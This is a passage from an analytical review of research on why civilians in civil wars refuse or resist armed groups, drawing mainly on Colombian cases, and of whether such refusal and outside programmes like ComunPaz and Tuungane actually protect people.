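Masullo tests his explanation against others by comparing the cases in pairs, starting with Joppaz and San José. In both places, paramilitaries had moved into FARC territory, several community leaders had been killed and more than half of the residents had fled. The level of danger therefore does not seem to explain why only San José refused openly. But San José had stronger organizations and more outside support, so perhaps its people were more confrontational simply because they had the means to be.

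Masullo answers this objection by comparing San José with the ATCC. Both had strong leaders, active local organizations and complicated campaigns, yet the ATCC was much less confrontational. So a high capacity to organize does not by itself lead people to refuse unilaterally. That capacity may still be necessary, since the students in San Carlos might have been more open with an organization like San José's behind them.

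Timing and fear could also explain the differences between these communities. The ATCC began ten years before San José, and by 1997 Church leaders in Urabá were already promoting peace communities, which gave the farmers a model that the Carare villagers did not have. Fear is also hard to separate from belief. People in San Carlos and La India may have avoided confrontation because they had seen activists die for it, whatever they thought of the activists' ideas.

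Masullo's evidence includes more than 150 interviews from 2014 and 2015 with leaders, ordinary participants, outside supporters and current or former combatants. He checked their memories against press articles and meeting minutes from the time. His study develops a theory but does not test it. He chose the three campaigns for their different forms and worked out his argument from them, so they cannot independently confirm it. He also had no armed community to compare them with, because many founders of Colombia's self-defense groups were dead or in prison and it was too dangerous to study them.

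### The Church's influence across Colombia

Ortega Poveda used academic sources and two national newspapers to build a dataset of Colombian resistance campaigns from 1985 to 2005. It covers protests, community militias and "sanctuaries," his term for unarmed communities that withhold cooperation or set up their own institutions. Newspapers probably missed many campaigns as discreet as Joppaz.

In his theory, people who are free to choose their methods start by asking how the rebels will respond. They judge this by how the rebels governed the area, especially whether they punished people fairly and listened to complaints. In one case, the FARC put a village leader on trial for opposing its plan to divide up land. The villagers defended him, and the FARC dropped the plan. Some of these peasants later helped found the ATCC. Cattle ranchers in the same municipality asked the FARC to lower its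 taxes, but the FARC began kidnapping ranchers, and the ranchers turned to militias.

Ortega Poveda expects norms to outweigh such calculations when a community depends on an outside ally that insists on nonviolence. Masullo thinks these allies have to work with beliefs people already hold, but Ortega Poveda argues that they can also introduce new ones, partly because they control money, training and contacts that the community needs.

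The town of Mogotes shows how strongly a community's refusal can depend on Church leaders. ELN guerrillas attacked the town in 1997 and took the mayor hostage, and 50 local leaders asked the Catholic Church for help. Priests and residents made pilgrimages to the guerrillas' camps and got the mayor released. In 1998 they founded an assembly with 240 elected representatives. Three years later, new Church leaders withdrew their support and transferred the priests involved, and the campaign ended.

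The Colombian Church did little to organize peace campaigns until the late 1980s but had a national peace policy by the 1990s. Ortega Poveda therefore analyzed the years before and after 1993 separately. In the earlier period, rebels with worse reputations were more likely to face militias. In the later period, communities were more likely to choose nonviolent resistance where the Church was more active. He measured the Church's activity by its peace initiatives and the local number of priests per capita.

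These results fit his theory, but the Church may have started peace initiatives where people already preferred nonviolence. Even if its presence did change what people chose, the statistics cannot separate the effect of its teaching from that of its practical help.

### How rebels respond to different demands

Ortega Poveda also asks when rebels will give in to a campaign and when they will try to crush it. He considers protests moderate because protesters ask only for less violence, and sanctuaries and militias radical because they also challenge the rebels' control of the area.

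He analyzes the problem with two game-theoretic models, which describe mathematically how each side should act given what it expects the other to do. One covers escalation from protest to a sanctuary, and the other from protest to a militia. In both, civilians challenge an arrangement that the rebels want to keep, and neither side knows how far the other is willing to go.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a commander loses 2 points by giving in to a protest and 6 by giving in to a sanctuary, because a sanctuary would also deprive him of supplies and authority. If he uses repression, he loses 1 point if the villagers back down and 4 if they keep resisting. If he thinks both responses are equally likely, his expected loss from repression is 2.5, so he should give in to the protest and repress the sanctuary. If he becomes 80 percent sure that the villagers will back down, the expected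 loss falls to 1.6, and he should repress the protest as well. The villagers are just as uncertain about him, so a misjudgment by either side can lead to a fight that both wanted to avoid.

Ortega Poveda's models predict that rebels are more likely to repress sanctuaries and militias than to repress protests. He checked this by comparing municipalities with and without each kind of campaign. He found that protests could win concessions and that rebels tended to retaliate harshly against communities that took up arms. The evidence on sanctuaries was weaker.

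This may be partly because his category of sanctuaries includes both the ATCC and San José, and rebels may treat a negotiated arrangement differently from a public ban. The models also focus on rebels, while paramilitaries and soldiers did most of the killing in San José. His results therefore do not show how dangerous it is to refuse all sides.

### Why other communities take up arms

In *Violent or non-violent action?*, Jentzsch and Masullo (2022) add the case of armed resistance that Masullo's earlier study lacked. They compare the ATCC with two communities in Mozambique, where the governing party, Frelimo, fought the Renamo rebels from 1976 to 1992. They argue that people tend to choose a form of resistance that they know how to carry out and that respected community members approve of.

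In the district of Mecubúri, the main army battalion was deployed elsewhere and Renamo's attacks were brutal. The government had organized village militias there before, and young men in one village already patrolled at night with knives, spears and arrows to stop thieves. In 1990 they invited a traditional healer to help them form a unit of the Naparama militia. He gave fighters a "vaccine" that they believed would protect them from bullets if they followed certain rules, such as fighting with blades instead of guns. Local people also considered blades more legitimate than guns for self-defense. Officials encouraged young men to join and forced some to.

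Jehovah's Witnesses in Carico, a village in the neighboring province, faced the same rebels and knew about Naparama, but they stayed unarmed. Their religion forbade them to fight or take sides, and they had already resisted persecution by Frelimo without violence. They refused to give Renamo food or labor, and after violent incidents they sent delegations to its bases to complain. Renamo had used abduction, rape and killings to try to make the community submit, and many residents had fled. Jentzsch and Masullo acknowledge that those who stayed were probably the most determined.

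Because both communities faced the same rebels, the nature of the armed group cannot explain why only one took up arms. But Carico is an extreme case, since few villages have such a clear and widely shared rule against fighting. The Witnesses also had little reason to expect help from a government that had detained them, while local officials supported Naparama.

A community's methods can also change. In the late 1970s, according to Ortega Poveda, the M-19 guerrilla group armed and trained militias that protected Nasa authorities in Cauca. The unarmed Indigenous Guard later formed in the same region.

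In southern Sudan, the Fertit formed a militia during the second civil war because their leaders believed the rebel Sudan People's Liberation Army was targeting their communities. *Third Actors and Civilian Agency*, a chapter from Jentzsch's book on militias, argues that villagers tend to form such groups during a certain kind of local stalemate. The side in control holds the main towns but is under constant threat, the surrounding areas keep changing hands, and neither side can protect civilians from widespread violence.

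Unarmed refusal tends to emerge in similar conditions, which supports Masullo's view that the course of the war helps explain when people resist but not how. The Fertit case provides less evidence about beliefs, because Jentzsch and Masullo mention it only briefly and do not examine what the Fertit thought about violence.

### How a self-defense force gets drawn into the war

A village militia usually starts as a small group whose members farm during the day, patrol at night and have few weapons. Jentzsch (2023), in *Civilian violent mobilization and the intensity of civil war in Mozambique*, still considers these part-time fighters civilians. Under international humanitarian law, however, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting.

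She describes three ways a militia can add to the violence. Rebels may retaliate against it and anyone they think supports it. After Naparama's early successes, Renamo made it a main target, attacked more civilians and created its own militia to fight it. A militia can also become one more armed group with its own interests, and its members may use it to settle private quarrels. Naparama fighters increasingly looted goods and killed civilians they suspected of working with Renamo.

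The state can also take over a militia, which gives the government extra fighters and lets it avoid responsibility for some of the violence. In Sierra Leone, the Kamajors began as part-time village defenders and became a full-time force after the government co-opted them.

In the Mozambican district of Lugela, Naparama had about 240 men under a local Frelimo official. They carried out joint operations with the army, and the administration gave them firearms after the militia's main leader, Manuel António, died in 1991. Jentzsch argues that this trust kept the unit under control and let it protect residents while keeping some independence. But Naparama sided with the army against Renamo, so it did not refuse to cooperate with all armed actors.

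Something similar happened in Apartadó, the municipality that includes San José. Former guerrillas of the Popular Liberation Army (EPL) founded a political party there after making peace with the government in 1991. The FARC and a dissident EPL faction began killing its members. According to Ortega Poveda, residents protested, and party leaders met rebel commanders to ask them to stop the attacks. When the killings continued, some of the former guerrillas formed armed self-defense groups in March 1992. After the FARC massacred civilians in the Apartadó neighborhood of La Chinita in 1994, these groups joined the paramilitaries.

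## The view that refusal works only when the armed group needs the people

The former guerrillas of Apartadó had their own political party, yet their appeals to the rebel commanders failed. A commander may ignore even an organized community with shared beliefs if he thinks he has nothing to lose by doing so. Some scholars therefore argue that refusal works when the armed group needs something that only the local people can provide, and fails when the group can get it elsewhere.

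### Sharp's theory of power

This view builds on the work of the American political scientist Gene Sharp. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) argues that rulers have no power of their own. He lists six sources they draw it from: their authority, the number of people who obey them, those people's skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favor obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation. Even punishment does, because police and soldiers have to carry it out and it fails if people keep disobeying afterward.

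Sharp adds that the more closely rulers control people's lives, the more help they need. This fits Arjona's finding that armed groups struggle to impose broad rule on villages that resist it. A group that wants only a tax and free passage needs less help, so refusal hurts it less.

Sharp expects refusal to thwart rulers in proportion to how many people and institutions refuse and how much the rulers depend on them. He also stresses independent organizations, because rulers can deal with unorganized subjects one at a time. His theory is therefore compatible with the views of both scholars who emphasize local organization and those who emphasize the armed group's needs.

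Martin (1989) argues in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* that dividing people into rulers and subjects is too simple. A company's workers could in principle all walk out, but differences in pay, skill, gender and ethnicity divide them, and the company can usually hire others. Martin also points out that subjects may depend on outsiders. A community that can feed and shelter itself is better able to resist, as San José's farmers found when armed groups blocked their road.

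### When the ruler needs nothing

Sharp's argument is weakest when a ruler wants little from the people who are refusing. In a 1989 book on Israel and Palestine, the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung proposed a remedy he called the "great chain of nonviolence." People who cannot influence their oppressor can look for others closer to him. Those intermediaries may persuade or pressure him themselves, or reach someone who can.

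*Nonviolence and Communication* (Martin and Varney, 2003) describes Galtung's chain as mainly psychological. Oppressors may feel so distant from their victims that the victims' suffering does not move them, and intermediaries can bridge the gap. Summy (1994) adds a material reason: a ruler can be as ruthless toward people who have nothing he needs as toward people he considers subhuman. In that case, a sympathetic intermediary must also control something the ruler does need, such as money, votes or soldiers.

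Gandhi's salt campaign of 1930 in British India is a well-known example of the chain. Police beat protesters who did not fight back, and their restraint seems to have made the police more ferocious. But the journalist Webb Miller reported the beatings abroad, and Martin and Varney argue that the campaign had its main effect through the outrage his reports caused in Britain, the United States and elsewhere.

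Rulers can also break the chain by replacing guards who sympathize with the resisters. In 1953, prisoners went on strike at Vorkuta, a Soviet labor camp in the far north. Summy reports that Russian guards sympathized with them, slipped in supplies and spread leaflets between the camps. The authorities replaced these guards with soldiers from the Asian republics who did not speak Russian. The strike eventually collapsed, partly because of food and fuel shortages, though the prisoners won some of their demands. An armed group gains a similar advantage when it brings in fighters who have no friends or relatives in the area.

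### What an armed group needs

A village has leverage over an armed group when it can hurt the group by withholding something the group needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. The village's leverage grows with the group's need and shrinks as the group finds other sources.

| What the group may need | How civilians can withhold it | What lets the group do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Staying silent | Its own scouts, or a few paid informers |
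| Food and shelter | Refusing to sell or to take fighters in | Supplies from outside the area |
| Labor and taxes | Stopping work or payment | Foreign funding, minerals or drugs |
| Recruits | Keeping young people at home | Fighters from other regions or countries |
| Legitimacy | Protesting and denouncing abuses | No political ambitions, or supporters elsewhere |
| Cover among civilians | Threatening to leave | Thick forest, or a plan to empty the land |

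Some armed groups funded by drugs still depend on the local population. Coca was the main source of income in the parts of Caquetá that the FARC held, and growing it required farmers. A group that only moves cocaine along a mountain trail needs much less from the people who live there. It wants to use the trail and have them keep quiet about it.

Threatening to leave works only on a group that wants people to stay. Guerrillas often do, because they hide among civilians. Their enemies may want the area empty for the same reason. A threat to leave would have had little effect on the paramilitaries who gave families around San José five days to get out.

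Complete refusal can also reduce a community's leverage, because a peace community has already stopped selling food to fighters and can no longer threaten to stop. It can still promise not to help an armed group's enemies, and it can damage the group's reputation if the group attacks. The lost leverage may help explain why the association on the Carare River (ATCC), which let fighters pass through and kept talking to them, reached agreements that San José never got.

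### Time, rivals and valuable land

Arjona argues that a commander values cooperation more when he expects to stay longer. In an invented example, buying food from local farmers saves him $30 a week compared with bringing it in from outside, but the farmers will sell only if his men stop abusing them. He could instead seize their stores, worth $500, but then they would all flee. If he expects to leave in four weeks, accepting the farmers' terms saves him $120, so he does better by looting. If he expects to stay for two years, accepting saves him about $3,100, so he should accept.

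The group's alternatives can matter just as much. If a new supply route cuts the savings from local food to $3 a week, two years of those savings are worth only about $310 to the commander, and looting pays even if he plans to stay.

A rival armed group nearby gives a commander a reason to accept a village's neutrality, since the village might otherwise inform for the other side, but it also shortens his time horizon and makes him more suspicious. Reichhold therefore makes no firm prediction about weak rebels in contested areas, who may give in to civilians, attack them or ignore them. An armed group can also care more about valuable land than local goodwill, as the FARC did around Toribío.

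### What armed groups cared about in three peace territories

Cécile Mouly, Esperanza Hernández Delgado and María Belén Garrido studied why armed groups complied with civilian demands in three Colombian peace territories: Samaniego, Las Mercedes and the ATCC's area. Peace Science Digest reports that they interviewed civilians and combatants between 2002 and 2018. Economic needs, such as local taxes, coca and food, often mattered less to the armed groups than other concerns.

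A guerrilla group that claimed to fight for the people looked bad when many of those people demanded that it stop hurting them. Guerrillas also needed civilians nearby for protection, so they were sensitive to civilians' threats to leave. Peace talks helped too, which is consistent with a paramilitary commander reportedly saying near San José that the talks were holding his men back.

Not all of this is evidence of dependence. Some fighters did not want to harm relatives, friends or neighbors, and others wanted to live up to their group's ideals. Such fighters may spare people they need nothing from.

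Mouly, Garrido and Annette Idler studied Samaniego, in southwestern Colombia, in an earlier paper based on fieldwork between 2011 and 2014. Peace Science Digest's *Civil Resistance Amid Civil War* summarizes it. In the late 1990s, residents resisted armed interference in their elections and declared the municipality a peace territory. Between 2004 and 2007, a mayor named Montúfar negotiated a pact among the armed groups and an agreement to remove land mines. From 2008, people in the mountains established an Indigenous reserve to govern themselves and stay out of renewed fighting.

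Homicides in Samaniego fell from 63 in 2003 to 24 in 2007. The researchers credit the movement's unity and the way it used the armed groups' reliance on local people and concern for their own reputations. But many of Colombia's paramilitaries demobilized in the same period, so the pact may not explain the whole decline. The researchers also describe gains under one mayor that disappeared under the next, which suggests that the armed groups' needs were not the only factor.

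### A guerrilla stronghold in Caquetá

Reichhold studied Caquetá because he expected resistance to be especially difficult there. The FARC had no serious rival in much of the countryside, and the village councils were part of its system of government. In August 1996, about 75,000 people joined a FARC-backed march against the spraying of coca fields. The department had fewer than half a million inhabitants. Many marchers were angry at the government, but the FARC also threatened to expropriate families who stayed home, and one man had to take part on crutches.

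In May and June 2017, Reichhold interviewed 76 civilians in places with different degrees of FARC control. He then spent two weeks in a FARC camp, shortly before the guerrillas gave up their weapons, and asked them about incidents civilians had described. He also searched archives in Bogotá.

He explains the rebels' responses with three factors. The first is whether civilians make moderate demands, such as changes to particular rules, or "maximalist" ones that challenge the rebels' authority. The second is the civilians' power, which comes from organization and from their standing with the rebels and the community. The third is the rebels' power, which depends on territory, weapons, money and popular support. He expects strong rebels to make concessions to respected people with moderate demands and to repress anyone who challenges their rule.

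Moderate demands did succeed. After peace talks collapsed in 2002, a new FARC unit arrived in the village of Campo Hermoso and killed several people, most of whom it accused of spying. A delegation that included the president of the village council traveled to the FARC's central command to complain, and the FARC removed the unit. In another village, a local militiaman kept out the Red Cross, which had offered to build a hostel for students who lived too far from school. A teacher went over his head to the front's commander and showed him pictures of children sleeping on concrete classroom floors. She told him, "They are your children," and he let the Red Cross in.

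These villagers took a risk by going around the local fighters, but the FARC's leaders gave up little by granting their requests. The FARC did not oppose public education, and in the 1990s it had already told front commanders to get approval before executing anyone. The villagers may have succeeded mostly because the leaders wanted the same things.

The FARC was much less tolerant of challenges to its political control. Between 1990 and 2010, it killed 36 officeholders and candidates in Caquetá, along with six other people in the same attacks. In April 2005, the 13 council members of Puerto Rico, a municipality in Caquetá, were ordered in a flyer to resign or die. They refused, and a month later the FARC killed six of them.

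The village of Remolinos del Caguán does not fit this pattern. Before the 2006 congressional elections, residents applauded the FARC's preferred candidate at a public meeting. The FARC then arranged their transport to the polls, where fewer than a quarter of them voted for him. Most ballots that chose a candidate went to an open opponent of the guerrillas, and the FARC did nothing in response. Because the ballot was secret, the FARC could not tell whom to punish. Punishing everyone would have revealed how little support it had and driven away people it relied on.

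This is strong evidence that an armed group's need for civilians can protect them. The rebels were powerful, the voters had no organized campaign, and Reichhold himself considers the voters' implicit demand maximalist. His conclusion that the FARC "consistently" repressed such challenges is therefore too strong. However, the vote did not win the voters any concessions.

Reichhold found that organization was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Personal ties to the FARC seemed to matter more, because hurting a veteran or a commander's friend could turn the group's own supporters against it. But the people with these ties were usually also the ones making moderate demands, so it is hard to tell from his cases which factor explains their success.

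### Rebels and their supporters in Côte d'Ivoire

Sebastian van Baalen compared four areas under the Forces Nouvelles, a rebel group that controlled about 60 percent of Côte d'Ivoire by 2003. According to Ratner in *The Limits of Non-Violence*, van Baalen used local newspapers and interviews with 93 people directly involved in rebel rule or civilian responses to it.

In the town of Odienné, a few landowning families controlled the cashew trade, on which much of the population depended. They could bring large numbers of people into the streets at a day's notice. The rebels gave a civilian council a veto over their decisions and negotiated taxes with traders. They also fired several commanders who they feared would provoke an uprising.

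Leaders in the south of the city of Man had kept their followers by distributing state funds. When the rebels took over, the money stopped and the leaders lost much of their influence. In a 2008 survey, nearly 50 percent more people in the south reported violence under rebel rule than in northern Man, where leaders had stronger networks.

The same rebels ruled both places, so the contrast supports the view that civilian organization matters. But van Baalen found that the rebels were responsive only in areas where they had a significant ethnic and political constituency. Strong local networks were necessary but not sufficient. The networks in Odienné also depended on jobs and patronage, so they may have lacked the trust that Arjona considers essential.

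Breslawski (2021), in *The Social Terrain of Rebel Held Territory*, makes a similar argument using data from many countries and interviews in Aceh, Indonesia. She thinks that whether rebels try to govern people or simply coerce them depends on whom they claim to fight for. Where they govern, the community's cohesion influences whether they give civilians a role.

She also finds that rebels often share power without pressure from civilians, because it saves them work. In Uganda, the National Resistance Army introduced village elections on its own initiative. A village may therefore have autonomy that it did not win through resistance, and could lose it if the rebels no longer needed its help.

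### Resistance to jihadist rule

Jihadist groups seem likely to need local people less than other rebels do, because they can draw fighters, money and religious endorsements from abroad. In *Confronting the Caliphate*, Svensson and Finnbogason (2019) searched news reports on 12 territories that such groups had governed, all of which had lasted at least six months and had civilian institutions. Organized nonviolent resistance took place in seven of them, with more than ten separate events in three of the seven.

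One of the three was northern Mali, where several groups seized power in 2012. Many of their commanders were foreigners, and they banned music, television and sports. In May, hundreds of people in the town of Gao protested the bans on television and playing soccer. In August, residents blocked the square where the Islamic police were going to cut off the hands of alleged thieves. Women's groups and other civic associations organized much of the resistance in the north.

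Foreign support evidently does not prevent resistance, and foreign rulers may even provoke it by ignoring local customs. But Svensson and Finnbogason studied why resistance begins, not whether it succeeds. The protests in Mali won some local victories, but it took a French-led military intervention in 2013 to end jihadist rule. News reports may also have missed quieter resistance elsewhere, especially in very violent places such as Iraq.

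In the Yemeni port of Mukalla, al-Qaeda's local branch took a milder approach in 2015. Most of its members were Yemenis. It left everyday government to a council of local notables, paid for public services and enforced few restrictions on dress or entertainment. The researchers found no organized resistance. The group had ruled other Yemeni towns harshly a few years earlier, and its leader later advised the jihadists in Mali to avoid Islamic punishments as far as possible.

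Mukalla complicates the idea that an armed group's dependence on civilians makes refusal work. A group that needs people's consent may treat them well enough that few want to refuse, and they may be safer without being any more autonomous.

### How organization can create a need for consent

Scholars who emphasize local organization reply that civilians can change how much an armed group depends on them. A commander who buys food from a hundred separate households can buy from the other eighty if twenty refuse. But if all hundred act through a council, he needs the same amount of food and has no one else to buy it from, so he has to deal with the council.

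The FARC's treatment of officials who defied its orders to resign supports this reply. It handed Toribío's mayor over to the Indigenous Guard, but the council members it killed in Puerto Rico had no comparable group to protect them. The FARC also had a political reason to avoid killing Indigenous people, because it presented itself as a champion of the poor and had publicly recognized Indigenous people's right to govern themselves. The rescuers took advantage of this by coming in large numbers.

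Arjona's comparison of Librea and Zama is even better evidence. The FARC's overall needs were probably similar in these neighboring villages, yet only Zama kept control of its own affairs.

A village council, however, cannot cut off an armed group's foreign funding or make the group need farmers on land it wants to empty. Local organizations can also end up serving the armed group, as many village councils did. When a farmer in Caquetá tried to avoid the 1996 march, the president of his council told him that everyone had to go, "dead or alive."

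### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The two explanations predict the same outcome in many places, because organized communities often face armed groups that need them. Their predictions differ most clearly where only one of these conditions is present.

| | The group needs local people | The group can do without them |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-organized community** | Both explanations expect refusal to have a fair chance | Organization should still bring some restraint, but dependence theory predicts failure |
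| **Poorly organized community** | Dependence theory predicts some restraint, but organization theory predicts failure | Both explanations expect refusal to fail |

Remolinos belongs in the lower left, and the FARC's restraint there supports dependence theory. San José's experience with the paramilitaries probably fits best in the upper right. The community survived, as organization theory would suggest, but its losses were so heavy that the case is only weak evidence against dependence theory.

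A better test would follow the same communities while an armed group's needs changed, for instance when a foreign sponsor cut off its money. If dependence is what matters, the group should start treating both organized and unorganized villages better. If organization matters more, the gap in how it treats them should stay about the same. If dependence and organization work only together, the organized villages should gain much more than the unorganized ones.

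In *Gone with the Rebels*, Gutiérrez and Voyvodic (2025) examine three parts of Colombia where new armed groups arrived after the FARC demobilized. They find that both community organization and the new group's capacity and ideology constrained what people could achieve, which suggests that neither explanation is enough by itself.

To test this view, researchers would need to measure how much an armed group depended on civilians before they knew how it had treated them. They could look at where its money, food and fighters came from. If they instead concluded that a group must have needed the people because it gave in to them, no evidence could count against the theory.

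## Whether refusal saves lives and whether outsiders can strengthen it

An armed group may give in to a village because it needs the people there, but that concession may not save lives. To know whether refusal saves lives, researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same people if they had obeyed, paid or fled. Nobody can observe that, so researchers compare villages that refused with villages that did not. These villages usually differ in other ways, which can make refusal look much more or much less effective than it is.

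### Why simple comparisons mislead

People often organize because armed groups have attacked them. Moreno León found that Colombian municipalities where armed groups had killed or wounded 5 percent of the population protested against them 14 percent more often than those where the figure was 4 percent. Above about 7 percent, more violence was associated with fewer protests. In the doctoral dissertation *Local Dynamics in Civil Wars*, Su found instead that frequent civilian mobilization was associated with less violence. Both findings could be right, because violence may provoke people to mobilize and their mobilization may then reduce it.

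In a hypothetical example with made-up numbers, refusal cuts killings by a quarter everywhere. Ten villages are in a dangerous valley and ten are in a quiet one, and most of the villages that refuse are in the dangerous valley.

| | Dangerous valley | Quiet valley |
|---|---|---|
| Villages that refuse | 8 | 2 |
| Deaths in each | 15 | 3 |
| Villages that obey | 2 | 8 |
| Deaths in each | 20 | 4 |

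The ten villages that refuse lose 126 people, an average of 12.6 each, while the ten that obey lose 72, an average of 7.2. A researcher who compared these averages would conclude that refusal had raised the death toll by 75 percent.

Comparing villages within the same valley would remove this error, but it could leave another that makes refusal look safer than it is. Armed groups may destroy some of the villages that defy them, and researchers can't hold workshops there afterward. Suppose that two of the eight refusing villages in the dangerous valley lost 45 people each and the survivors fled, while the other six lost five each. The average is still 15. But a researcher who visits only inhabited villages will find five deaths in each village that refused and 20 in each that obeyed, and will conclude that refusal cuts killings by 75 percent.

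Creating Safer Space (2024), a research network, reports that all 26 of its project teams, working in eleven countries, found evidence that local forms of protection make civilians safer. This uniform result is less surprising if the teams mostly went to places where people were still practicing this kind of protection.

Armed groups may also move their killing elsewhere. Suppose half the villages in the dangerous valley refuse and lose 15 people each instead of 20, but the armed group compensates by killing 25 instead of 20 in each of the other villages. Comparing the two halves would suggest that refusal saves ten lives per village, yet the valley has lost as many people as if nobody had refused. The lower homicide rates that Kaplan found in municipalities with many juntas could partly reflect killings that moved to other municipalities.

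The answer can also depend on which years a study covers. On January 27, 2005, paramilitaries killed six Ecuadorians in La Dorada, a hamlet in southern Colombia. Residents protested the next day, and over the following months, Moreno León writes, the paramilitaries threatened and killed some of the organizers. A study that ended that year would include the reprisals but miss any restraint that came later. San José also suffered heavy losses in its first months, and a study that began after the worst reprisals would miss them and include only what followed.

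Even with a perfect count, researchers would need to specify what they are comparing refusal with. In Zamfara, in northwestern Nigeria, Imrana Buba found that many vulnerable communities fled or kept paying militias for protection. He concluded that payment escalates the violence and suggested planned flight to safer areas. So refusal might be safer than paying but more dangerous than leaving. Leaving can also be temporary. Moreno León describes how Indigenous and Afro-Colombian communities warn one another that fighters are coming, move for a time to places where related organizations will support them, and later return to their land.

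### An experiment in former FARC territory

*Preventing Rebel Resurgence after Civil War* reports an experiment with ComunPaz, a program in parts of Colombia that the FARC had once dominated. Because researchers can't randomly assign villages to defy armed groups, they randomly chose which villages got help with the local institutions that may make refusal possible.

The study covered 149 communities in 24 municipalities, each with fewer than 5,000 people. About 81 percent of the residents surveyed said an armed group had controlled their community at some point. The researchers randomly assigned 72 communities to the program and compared them with the other 77.

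ComunPaz tried to get juntas to work with police officers and with Police Inspectors, municipal officials outside the police force who handle petty crimes and disputes. Organizers held four one-day workshops for each community over three months, between October 2018 and May 2019. Officials and junta members first learned in separate sessions what each of them was legally allowed to do. They then met to decide who should handle which disputes. Finally, they presented the plan to residents and posted it in a central place. This took about ten hours per community and cost about $1,000.

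About seven months after the program ended, a survey firm interviewed residents and local leaders in every community, as well as police commanders and Police Inspectors.

| Answer to the survey | Communities without the program | Difference in communities with it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders who reported an unresolved dispute in the community | 57.9% | 9.3 points lower |
| Leaders who reported a violent dispute in the community | 20.3% | 5.1 points lower, just short of the usual standard of significance |
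| Residents who reported an unresolved dispute in their household | 33.8% | No clear difference |
| Residents who reported a violent dispute in their household | 6.4% | No clear difference |
| Residents who trusted armed groups | 3.3% | 1.5 points lower |
| Police Inspectors who trusted the junta | 29.3% | 18.7 points higher |

Leaders in the program also reported more trust among junta members. Residents relied somewhat less on armed groups, as measured mainly by their beliefs about their neighbors. The share who thought others in the community took real disputes to an armed group was almost half the share in communities without the program. This could matter for collective refusal, which depends on what people expect of their neighbors.

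But fewer than 1 percent of residents in the comparison communities had asked an armed group to help with a real dispute, so the program could hardly have lowered that share. The researchers also used a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list are true of them without saying which ones. It found no drop in reliance on armed groups, though the sample was too small to rule one out.

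Many other outcomes did not change. Residents did not rely on juntas or the police more than people elsewhere did, trust juntas more, or know more about a junta's legal powers. They also agreed no more often about who should settle a given dispute. Leaders reported fewer unresolved disputes, although nobody seemed to be resolving more of them. The researchers suspect that the workshops helped neighbors get along, so fewer disputes began. Residents and leaders in the program were more likely to say that their community had no serious sources of dispute, but the difference could be due to chance.

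The researchers also tested what people would do by giving residents a petition that asked municipal authorities to help more with local disputes and telling them to deliver it to the junta's president. Juntas in the program were 17.8 percentage points less likely to receive any petitions, though data were missing for 32 of the 149 communities. The researchers think the program had already met the demand for help. Another possible explanation is that the program did not make people any readier to act.

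ComunPaz can't show whether better local institutions save lives, because the researchers had no official figures on violence for places this small. They also left out municipalities with ongoing violence or an armed group in control, where the workshops would have been dangerous. Since the program brought villagers closer to the police, San José's rules would have barred the community from taking part.

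The experiment provides some evidence about the first step in Arjona's argument, the need for good local institutions. Ten hours of workshops seem to have made juntas work better, which is a useful improvement for very little money. But residents did not come to trust the juntas more, and trust is half of what Arjona means by institutional quality.

### Village democracy in eastern Congo

Tuungane, a far larger program in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, tried to change how villages governed themselves. *Institutional Change by Imitation* (Humphreys, Sánchez de la Sierra and Van der Windt, 2017) evaluated it. 1,250 villages, with about 1.78 million people, were randomly assigned to take part, and a similar number were assigned not to. The program cost $46 million, or about $37,000 per village.

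Villagers received training in elections and accounting, then elected a committee to choose a development project, which the villagers had to approve. Over four years the committee managed outside money for the project and answered for it at frequent public meetings. The program's backers hoped that practicing democracy in this way would lead villagers to run other village business democratically too.

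To find out whether they did, the researchers offered $1,000 to each of 560 villages, half of which had been in the program. The villages could spend the money on anything and make the decision however they liked. Observers and auditors then tracked who took part in the decision, how much the leaders told everyone else, whether the chief's wishes prevailed and whether any money went missing.

Villages that had spent four years in the program handled the grant no more democratically than the others. Humphreys and colleagues found no effect on neighboring villages either. They checked whether a small sample, poor implementation or a backlash by local elites explained the result and concluded that none did. When they surveyed 12 of the program's managers before collecting the final data, most thought improvements were possible or very likely. Seven researchers who worked in the region were more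 doubtful that chiefs would become more accountable.

The chiefs' power may explain why so little changed. A village chief usually governs for life, and by custom chiefs ultimately own the land and let families farm it, often in return for a tax. The elected committee worked alongside the chief and did not reduce this power. Villagers could learn to hold a committee to account and still have good reasons not to challenge the chief who controlled their land.

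ComunPaz worked through councils that villagers already had, which may be why it achieved more than Tuungane. But the two studies measured different things. Most of ComunPaz's gains appeared in what people told interviewers. The petitions showed no greater willingness to act, and leaders were no more likely to set up a WhatsApp group with the authorities. Tuungane faced a harder test because researchers watched villagers divide up real money.

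Neither program served people who, like San José's founders, had already decided to refuse armed groups. Outsiders may be better at supporting such a decision than at creating the conditions for it.

### Accompaniment and aid

The best-known form of outside support is accompaniment by unarmed observers, such as the PBI volunteers in San José. Their presence is meant to deter attackers who care about their reputation or fear punishment, because the observers can publicize an attack. The Global Observatory cites a count of more than 50 organizations that have used this and related methods in 35 conflict areas since 1990.

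*Soldiers, Civilians and Peacekeeping* describes a camp where women risked attack by armed men when they left to do chores. Older women often went to spare younger ones the risk. Teams of two or more trained civilians then began going with the women, and over the next year nobody attacked a woman who was accompanied.

This is encouraging because the women had faced real danger on the same kind of trip. The evidence would be stronger if it included the number of accompanied trips and the number of attacks on women who went alone. If men avoided the accompanied groups and attacked other women instead, the teams protected the people they walked with but did not reduce the total number of attacks. An outside evaluation in Mindanao, which The Global Observatory also cites, drew on what armed actors on both sides said about the presence of a Nonviolent Peaceforce team. Such testimony can help show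 whether observers affect commanders' decisions, though commanders may also want to look considerate.

Accompaniment has not made San José safe, as its death toll shows, but more people might have died without it. Communities in extreme danger are more likely to receive observers, so comparing accompanied communities with others has the same problem as comparing the two valleys.

Foreign aid that passes through nongovernmental organizations may help people organize. Moreno León found that each additional aid project in a Colombian municipality was associated with 4.4 percent more protests against armed groups. He suggests that these organizations can reward people who stay and contribute, teach them to work together, and make armed groups more worried about foreign disapproval. But he acknowledges that donors may prefer communities that are already well organized. More protests also do not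 necessarily mean fewer deaths.

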